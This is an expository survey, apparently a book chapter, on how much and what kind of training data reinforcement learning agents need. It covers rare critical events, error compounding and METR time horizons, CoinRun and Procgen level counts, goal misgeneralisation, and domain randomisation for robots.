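Their appendix gives a mathematical argument for a possible remedy. Let X be a number computed from each piece of data, such as its contribution to a training update, and let ρ_B be the share of data that contain critical events. If X averages zero over the ordinary data, those data add only noise. Setting X to zero for them leaves its expected value unchanged and reduces its variance to at most ρ_B times the former value, provided that X varies at least as much over the ordinary data as over the critical data.

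If critical events occur in one trip out of 10,000, the variance could fall by a factor of 10,000. But the cars must still make 10,000 trips to record one such event, so the method makes better use of the data without shortening the collection. The method also depends on knowing which data contribute nothing on average, and ordinary driving still contributes a lot when a car is learning to keep to its lane.

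More recent work tries to give agents more critical moments or to teach them more with each one. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving agent against an adversary, a second program that disturbs it. Earlier methods let the adversary attack continuously. This one limits the number of attacks, so that the adversary learns to pick the moments when a disturbance is most likely to cause a crash. But so few attacks produce little adversarial data, which brings back a form of rarity. The adversary's choices also don't show how often such moments occur on real roads, so a developer would still need another source for importance weights.

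*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an agent that learns to handle a hazard it had not met before, a previously hidden pedestrian. Trial and error often ended in an immediate collision. During training, an expert takes temporary control when the risk rises, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. It then handles similar hazards better, without a substantial loss of driving efficiency.

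The expert probably lowers m in the count m/q, because the agent learns more from a successful escape than from a crash in the first second. The researchers ran the test in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they built the hazard themselves. A fleet of real cars would first have to encounter the hazard, and no teaching method changes how many trips that takes.

### Errors over long tasks

Long tasks require a much lower error rate per step than short ones. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any error makes the task fail, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

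| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

To complete 99% of 1,000-step tasks, an agent can fail on only about one step in 100,000. Conditions that occur once in 100,000 steps therefore start to matter, and collecting 100 examples of one such condition takes about 10 million steps. Since each episode supplies 1,000 steps, that is 10,000 episodes. But if the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the training algorithm must identify which of the 1,000 steps caused a failure.

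Real errors are rarely independent. If the same number of failed steps are concentrated in fewer episodes, more episodes finish without error, and the overall success rate is higher than the figure in the table.

Agents can also recover from errors. Suppose an agent makes an error on one step in 1,000 but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Ignoring the extra steps for repairs, this has the same effect as making a tenth as many errors. The fatal error rate falls to one in 10,000 steps, and success over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Recovery can't help if a step is irreversible, such as a payment that the shop cannot get back.

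Recovering from mistakes needs its own training data, because an agent makes fewer mistakes as it improves and so gets less practice at repairing them. A developer can oversample here too, by starting some episodes just after a mistake, for example with a wrong entry already in the database.

Some evidence suggests that newer language models recover better from mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared transcripts of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model. They observed that the later model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had already failed. They read only failed runs, so the comparison can't show how often recovering from a mistake led a model to complete the task.

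### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The paper by Kwa and colleagues introduced a measure of how success falls with task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since updated the measure and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the chance of success against human working time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives the agent a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

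Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. To explain the gap, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Success on a task of length t then has probability 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32h, or about a third of the 50% horizon.

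The table compares this with METR's original results for two models. tdo (2025) relayed the GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |

The 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon rose by two minutes, which would be very little progress for an owner who needs reliable work.

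The figures are uncertain, however. *The Autonomous Frontier*, an online book chapter, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so an error in its slope changes the gap between them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated the 50% horizon at 5 h 20 min, using a larger set of tasks. METR made this estimate before correcting a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026.

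Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI systems as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Success rates should therefore change little over that range, so a small error in them could move the estimated 80% horizon by many minutes.

### Why success may fall so early

In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task proceeds if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. On this reading, an agent that gets through the first part of a task is less likely to fail in each later minute.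 Opus 4.5 had about the same k as other models, although a lower k would have explained the unusually early fall in its success rate. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected noise.

Differences between tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose that, at every task length, the agent has a half-life of 24 hours on half the tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success rate crosses 50% at about 3 h 25 min and 80% at about 41 minutes. The ratio is five, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that METR's type of curve can always come from a mixture of constant rates if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 easily meets this condition, so its curve cannot show that failure rates decline within tasks.

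METR reports large differences in success rate between tasks. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only 3% of the time.

Repeated runs can also test whether the failure rate changes within tasks. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at one task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, even if tasks differ in difficulty. If the rate never rises during a task, the longer task must be at least twice as long for the two outcomes to be equally likely. Zhao found that it was less than twice as long for all five leading models in METR's original data, which is evidence against a declining rate.

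The result is less clear in the newer data. Three of the five leading models that could be put through the stricter form of the test showed the same result, but when Zhao used only tasks with directly measured human times, none of ten models did. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which the data can't confirm. Even a firm result could mean either that failures become more likely as a task proceeds or that longer tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths to distinguish between these explanations.

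The differences between tasks are probably the more useful finding for choosing training data, because an agent that always fails the same third of its tasks needs practice on whatever those tasks have in common.

None of this gives a trustworthy horizon for 99% success. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that neither curve fits the data better. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

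### The longest horizons, and results at work

METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it was using in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 is below that limit, at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of how high its time horizon might be.

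Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new task set includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal also writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If this is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 50% horizon is still four to six times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours.

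Success rates on actual work are lower. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention in October 2026, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. If agents failed at the same constant rate on every task, doubling the length would square the success rate, to about 21%. As before, success falls more slowly than that, possibly because the tasks vary in difficulty.

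Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Part of the difference may come from the mix of tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while real research often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

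## How many different scenarios generalisation needs

Repeating the same scenarios helps generalisation only up to a point, so a developer needs to know how many different ones to collect. Researchers have measured this mainly in video games, because a program can easily generate new levels. The number needed ranges from about 1,000 levels to about 100,000, depending on the game.

### Why more episodes on the same scenarios are not enough

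An agent can earn a high reward in training either by learning the intended skill or by memorising what to do in each training scenario. A large neural network can memorise many scenarios. Once the agent earns the full reward on every training scenario, further training on those scenarios provides little signal to change its behaviour.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Procgen, showed how misleading training scores can be. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, starting each episode on the first level and advancing each time they completed one. They rarely got past the twentieth. In most of the games, agents became competent on the first several levels, but when tested on random sequences, they had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

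Even without memorising, an agent can fail to generalise, because several policies can earn the same reward in training and still act differently elsewhere. Suppose every refund request in a shop's training data comes from a customer who paid by card. An agent that always refunds to a card then earns the same reward as one that refunds to the original method of payment. A few requests from customers who paid with a gift voucher would distinguish the two agents, but a million more card requests would not.

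### When a visible condition is effectively hidden

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that training on a limited number of scenarios creates hidden information even when the agent can see everything relevant. Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map, which shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo.

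The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so following the map brings more reward there than looking through the windows. In a new zoo, it may misread an unfamiliar drawing. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but training gave it no reason to. With more training zoos, it would get better at reading new maps, and once it read more than 95% of them correctly, following the map would be the right choice.

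This complicates the earlier advice to sort conditions by whether the agent can detect them before it acts, because an agent may have the information it needs without having learned to use it. The map shows where the otters are, but a robot that has trained on too few maps can't use it. Similarly, a customer may say that her parcel was a gift in words the agent hasn't learned to connect with gift returns.

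Ghosh and colleagues express the argument in terms of the environments that are still possible after training. Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training scenarios, and let M be one environment consistent with D. For the robot, each M is a different way in which the unfamiliar maps might correspond to real locations. The expected reward of a policy π in a new scenario is

J(π) = E[J_M(π)], averaged over environments M drawn from P(M | D).

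J_M(π) is the policy's expected reward if M is the true environment, and P(M | D) is the probability of M given the training data. The equation holds if the probabilities assigned to environments before training were correct. The best policy for new scenarios maximises this average. Standard training instead finds the best policy for a single environment made up of the training scenarios. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily worse on the average. They also show that the best policy may take actions that are not the best in any possible environment. Looking through windows is one such action, since a robot that knew how to read the map would never do it.

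The researchers tested the idea on a guessing game with small pictures of clothing. The agent guesses which item a picture shows until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. On a new picture, an agent trained with DQN either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer on every later turn. Two modified versions did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the remaining answers in order of likelihood. All three did equally well on the training pictures.

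Suppose an agent estimates that a new picture has a 70% chance of showing a shirt, 20% a coat and 10% a dress. If it guesses from most to least likely, it makes 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 wrong guesses on average. If it repeats "shirt" for up to 20 turns, it averages 0.3 × 20 = 6. An agent with no memory of its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and averages about 1.6 wrong guesses.

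Training gave the agent little chance to learn how to recover from a wrong guess, because by the end it had memorised the training pictures and rarely guessed wrong.

### Level counts in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin gives the only reward.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, where almost every episode was a new level. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so the agents differed in the variety of their practice but not the amount. The agents with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them. If the agents with 100 levels played about as many episodes, they played each level about 20,000 times.

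The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs, for two neural networks.

| Levels in training | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
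| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the smaller network overfit substantially, meaning it did much better on training levels than on new ones. It still had a small gap between the two at 16,000.

The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the size of its network. The larger network did slightly better on new levels after training on 500 levels than the smaller network did after training on 4,000. But when both trained on only 100 levels, the larger network had no advantage.

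The benefit of adding training levels eventually shrinks. The larger network's failure rate on new levels fell from 33% with 100 training levels to 4.1% with 4,000, then to 2.2% with 16,000 and 1.7% with unlimited levels.

### Why the number differs between games

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. The agent sees only the nearest 9 by 9 squares, so it has to remember where it has been. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes, many times the number the larger network needed in CoinRun.

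Procgen extended the comparison to 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets, and they needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The standard protocol uses far fewer, with 200 levels in the easy setting and 500 in the hard setting. The researchers chose 500 because it is close to the point where generalisation begins, which makes it useful for comparing training methods but a poor guide to how much data a developer should collect.

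Far fewer levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple puzzles in which an agent moves through rooms on a grid, opening doors and picking up objects. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents trained on 1,000 levels did about as well on new levels as on their training levels. For two Procgen games, the paper reports that this took over 10,000 levels.

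Andres and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variability of Procgen levels. The form of the input probably matters too. A MiniGrid agent receives the type and colour of each nearby object directly, while a Procgen agent receives an image and has to learn to ignore changes in the background. The comparison is rough because the MiniGrid agents also used a different training method.

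A developer therefore can't take the required number of scenarios from another task, but can estimate it by training agents on, say, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 scenarios and testing each agent on the same set of new ones. In CoinRun, going from 2,000 to 4,000 levels cut the larger network's failures from 9.1% to 4.1%, a clear sign that more levels were still worth collecting.

### When more levels also raise training scores

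Adding training levels gives an agent more to learn, which can lower its score on those levels. The smaller CoinRun network's score on its training levels fell from 99.5% to about 90% as the number of levels grew. In Procgen, however, adding levels past a certain number often improved agents' scores on the training levels as well.

The CoinRun paper gives figures for a harder version of the game, CoinRun-Platforms. The levels are larger, with several coins scattered about, and the agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack. Each coin earns 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The table gives average scores after 2 billion steps.

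| Levels in training | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4, then rose to 16.0. With only three training runs per row, the difference between the first and last scores is uncertain, but the rise from 10.4 to 16.0 is far larger than the variation between runs.

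Cobbe and colleagues suggest in both papers that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum, because skills learned on the easy levels help with the harder ones. In eight of the Procgen games, they also trained agents on a single hard level. After 200 million steps, the agents had an average score of zero, because a random agent is extremely unlikely to find any reward on such a level. Even a developer who cares about only one hard scenario may therefore have to include others in training.

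The table also shows that a small generalisation gap can be a poor reason to stop collecting data. Agents trained on 6,400 levels had a gap of only 0.3 points, but agents trained on unlimited levels scored 4.5 points more on new levels.

More variety did raise the failure rate on training levels in ordinary CoinRun, even with the larger network. Agents trained on 100 levels failed on 0.6% of them, while agents trained on unlimited levels failed on nearly 2% of theirs. Training on only 100 levels therefore cuts failures to about a third if the agent will never face any others, but an agent trained this way fails on a third of new levels.

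So the degree to which variety hinders training depends on how hard each scenario is to learn on its own, how large the network is and how long training lasts. The agents in CoinRun-Platforms, for example, were still improving when training stopped. In a longer run with unlimited levels, their scores levelled off at about 20 points after 6 billion steps.

### Getting more from a limited number of levels

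When new scenarios are hard to produce, other changes to training can still improve generalisation. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues tested such changes with a fixed set of 500 levels. Several standard methods for training image classifiers helped, such as covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more, although those agents trained for twice as long as most of the others.

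A possible explanation, from the theory of Ghosh and colleagues, is that an agent that sometimes acts at random won't repeat the same mistake for ever. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation, and adding the same amount everywhere can fail badly in other tasks.

Their own method, Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP), tries to reflect that uncertainty:

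1. The training program draws several random sets from the training levels. The sets overlap, because the same level can appear in more than one.
2. It trains a separate policy on each set.
3. It forms a combined policy by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of the separate policies assigns to it, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.
4. During training, it penalises each separate policy for differing from the combined one.

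The separate policies should mostly agree on a familiar level, so the combined policy acts decisively. If they disagree, as they may on an unfamiliar level, it tries several actions.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies and 200 training levels, on four Procgen games where earlier work had found large gaps. LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the PPO agent's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of an untrained agent, a decline that LEEP avoided. Training several policies without the penalty also beat PPO but did less well than the full LEEP method.

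These gains come from the same levels, though Ghosh and colleagues describe four policies as a crude approximation to the full range of possible environments. The method may be hard to extend to better approximations.

### Dangerous failures on new levels

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, looked separately at failures that would be dangerous. Their first environment was a five-by-five grid with one goal square and one lava square. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe.

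Agents that performed perfectly in training often stepped into lava on new grids. A standard DQN agent still did this after training on 1,000 different grids, even though it had encountered lava throughout training and the rules never changed.

The researchers tried two remedies. One averages the outputs of nine separately trained networks. The other adds a blocker, a second network that learns from the training record which actions lead directly into lava. When the blocker classifies the agent's chosen action as dangerous, the program moves on to the agent's next choice. Both remedies reduced catastrophes significantly. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker also stopped safe actions.

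Kenton and colleagues then used a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. They trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, ranging from 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents did not significantly reduce falls into lava. The researchers suspect this is because an agent in CoinRun jumps several steps before it lands in the lava and cannot change course in mid-air, whereas an agent in the grid steps directly into the lava.

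The five agents were more useful as a warning system. Each estimated its future reward, and when they had trained on only 10 levels, the size of their disagreement helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead. A developer could use this signal to call for human help. It helped less with predictions further ahead, which limits its value here, because a warning one step before the lava comes too late if the agent has already jumped.

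### Variety within the same scenarios

Extra episodes on old scenarios can still help if the agent does something different in them. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained agents to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms, from 40 starting situations. The agents explored by sometimes taking random actions, and the researchers gradually reduced the share of these actions over anything from the first 50,000 steps to all 500,000. The agents learned from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that kept everything in this experiment.

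Longer exploration filled the buffer with more varied experience. This hardly changed the agents' results on the 40 training situations, but it improved their results from new starting points in the same rooms. An agent that always takes the best route from its usual starting point sees only a small part of the rooms, so if it later starts somewhere else, it may have to act in parts it never visited.

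Longer exploration also helped in room layouts the agents had never seen. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't cover this case, because agents can't reach the new layouts by exploring the old ones. Weltevrede and colleagues think that more varied experience gave the networks more useful internal representations. They averaged each result over 100 training runs, which makes the trend fairly trustworthy, but only for this small environment.

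Variety also matters in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying recorded actions instead of by trial and error. Andres and colleagues recorded an agent at three stages of its training and used the recordings to prepare new agents for reinforcement learning. They found that the diversity of the recordings mattered more than their quality in two Procgen games.

Quality still made a difference in MiniGrid. In one puzzle, agents that started by copying the best recordings reached a good score after about 0.6 million steps, compared with 1.6 million for the middle set and 4.5 million for the worst. The best and middle sets covered about the same number of levels, 250 and 259, so the gap between them probably comes from quality. The worst set covered only 88 levels, so its result could reflect low variety as well as low quality. Copying alone was never enough for agents to generalise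 to the full range of levels, so they needed further reinforcement learning.

### The misplaced coin

A large number of levels doesn't help if they all share a misleading feature. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

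Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. On the training levels, running to the right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, and another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have changed that.

The success rate alone can hide the problem, because any agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The standard agent's extra 3.6 percentage points may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

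When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000), agents ran past it much less often, and larger shares helped further.

The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere in training, either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied its position within the last 20% of the level, and the agents learned to fetch coins from anywhere. A little variation helped less in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged that region step by step. The mouse did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but it continued to rely on the location until the region was quite large.

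Changing the proportions of objects in an environment can be enough to expose a wrong goal. In another game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. A shop's agent could form a similar habit if one resource is always scarce in its training data.

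Sometimes the training data leave the intended goal undefined. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Because the training target was always both yellow and a line, the data didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. A developer who cares which one the agent learns has to include lines in other colours, or yellow objects that earn no reward.

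When choosing training data, it helps to list the features that always accompany success and to include some scenarios that break each link. The list will probably be incomplete, since few people would have thought to include the coin's position. Data from the setting where the agent will be used may help fill the gaps, even without rewards. The 2023 paper describes an agent that continued to learn on levels with moved coins, without reward information from those levels. In a situation where the standard agent got stuck, this one went back for the coin.

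## Choosing how widely to vary a simulator

A game generator can produce new levels of the same game an agent will play, but no simulator copies a real robot and its surroundings exactly. The simulated floor may be harder than the real one, or the simulated motors may respond too quickly. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random during training so that the agent learns a policy that works across a range of values. If that range includes the real system's values, the policy has a good chance of working on the real robot without further training.

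### From measurements to ranges

The roboticist Yonghyeon Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends measuring the real system as well as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. With a final step for adjustments, the procedure is as follows:

1. List the settings that affect the task and may differ between the simulator and the real system, such as the robot's mass, its grip on the floor and the strength of its motors.
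2. Measure what can be measured, and compare simulated and real movements at the speeds the task requires.
3. Set a range around each measured value to cover the remaining uncertainty.
4. Train the agent, drawing new values from these ranges for each episode.
5. Test the policy at the measured values, known as the nominal settings, then at values held out of training, and finally in stages on the real system.
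6. Widen, narrow or shift the ranges in light of the results, and train again.

Delay is a good example of something to measure. In many simulators, time does not advance while the policy computes its next action. A real robot keeps moving, so the action arrives late and is based on an outdated measurement. An agent that acts 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds between actions, and a delay of that length could ruin a policy trained without one.

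Choosing the ranges gets harder as the number of settings grows. Suppose a developer measures ten settings, with independent and normally distributed errors, and extends each range two standard errors on either side of the measured value. Each range has a 95.45% chance of containing the true value, but the chance that all ten do is 0.9545^10, or 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 2.8 standard errors on each side.

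If the program draws ten settings independently and uniformly, only about one simulated robot in 1,000 (0.5^10) has all ten in the middle half of their ranges, so the agent hardly ever practises on a robot close to nominal in every respect. This is a reason to vary fewer settings, though it does little harm if most of them barely affect the task.

Some settings also depend on each other. A heavier battery raises a robot's mass and moves its centre of gravity, so sampling mass and centre of gravity separately produces robots that nobody could build. Lee warns that training on implausible combinations can teach the agent the wrong lessons.

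### Too narrow or too wide

If the range of simulator parameters is too narrow, the real system may lie outside it. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) also describe how a policy that trains on too wide a range may learn slowly or perform poorly.

A wide range of simulator settings can hurt performance in two ways. If the agent can't tell which settings it is facing, it may learn to be cautious everywhere, as the car did when it trained with too much ice. A wide range also gives the agent more to learn, so its training may end before it handles any of the settings well. Longer training or a larger network can help only with the second problem.

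### Three ranges for a walking robot

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three ranges for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The table gives some of the settings and the resulting root-mean-square error between the commanded and actual forward speed.

| | Narrow | Intermediate | Wide |
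|---|---|---|---|
| Ground friction (normal = 1) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Mass of each part (normal = 1) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

These errors come from simulation. The policies trained in the simulator Isaac Gym, and the intermediate figure matches the result of a test in a second simulator, MuJoCo, at nominal settings and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. The other two figures presumably come from the same test.

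The narrow range gave the largest error even though the test used nominal settings, probably because the two simulators compute movement and ground contact differently. A policy can need to tolerate such differences even when every listed setting is correct. The wide range gave an error about a third higher than the intermediate range, which Cha and colleagues attribute to the policy's caution.

Sideways walking and turning hardly changed between the three ranges, so the best width can depend on which movement matters most. The study widened nearly all the settings together, so it can't show which of them caused the difference.

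The exact figures also need some caution. In another nominal test in the same paper, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation averaged only 0.42 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s. With a constant command, that shortfall implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s, nearly twice the reported 0.201. The two tests may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

### Losing on the training range

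A policy can even do badly on the range it trained on. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found an example in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, which compared domain randomisation with adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second agent, the adversary, disturbs the first and earns more reward the worse the first one does. Here the adversary added its own commands to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of their maximum strength.

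A single adversary can be too predictable. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north and may become unstable once the wind stops. They therefore trained some agents against three or five adversaries, choosing one at random for each episode.

The researchers used three simulated robots. For Half-Cheetah and Ant, domain randomisation varied friction from 0.1 to 0.9 times its normal value and torso mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times. For Hopper, both ranges were 0.7 to 1.3 times. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs when the test covered the same ranges.

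| Training method | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 5,659 | 1,182 | 6,336 |
| Domain randomisation | 3,864 | 2,662 | 6,743 |
| One adversary | 5,593 | 1,094 | 6,349 |
| Five adversaries | 6,323 | 2,021 | 6,438 |

Domain randomisation was the only method that varied friction or mass in training. It did best on Hopper and Ant, but on Half-Cheetah it scored far below every other method, including training without any disturbance.

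Vinitsky and colleagues observed that the Half-Cheetah agents did much better at low friction and sacrificed performance at the other values. This trade-off can't be the whole explanation, because a lower average on the training range means that training failed to find the best policy, as in the Atari games with added noise. The researchers also blame difficulties in learning. When they moved the friction range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. The new range is slightly wider than the old one, so where the range lies can matter as much as its width.

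Adversarial training doesn't require a list of uncertain settings, but it does require other choices, such as the number of adversaries. On Hopper, results on held-out tests improved with up to three adversaries, then generally declined. Total training was fixed, so each extra adversary left less practice for the others.

### Four ways to judge a policy across a range

Ordinary domain randomisation maximises average reward, but a developer may care more about the worst conditions. Let J(π, θ) be the expected total reward of policy π with settings θ. Four common objectives are:

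- **Mean return:** maximise Σ P_train(θ) · J(π, θ), summed over all settings.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** maximise the average of J(π, θ) over the worst share α of cases, such as the worst 10%.
- **Worst case:** maximise the lowest value of J(π, θ) in any setting.
- **Minimax regret:** minimise the largest value of J*(θ) − J(π, θ), where J*(θ) is the best reward that any policy can earn with settings θ. The difference is the policy's regret.

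Suppose a robot can use one of two policies, with these invented scores:

| | Low friction | Normal friction | High friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Cautious policy | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Share of use | 5% | 90% | 5% |

If no other policy does better in any column, the best achievable scores are 70, 100 and 70. The fast policy then has regrets of 50, 0 and 40, and the cautious policy has regrets of 0, 25 and 0.

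| Objective | Fast | Cautious | Better policy | Frequencies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 92.5 | 74.5 | Fast | Those of all settings |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 25 | 70 | Cautious | Those of the bad settings |
| Worst case | 20 | 70 | Cautious | None |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 50 | 25 | Cautious | None |

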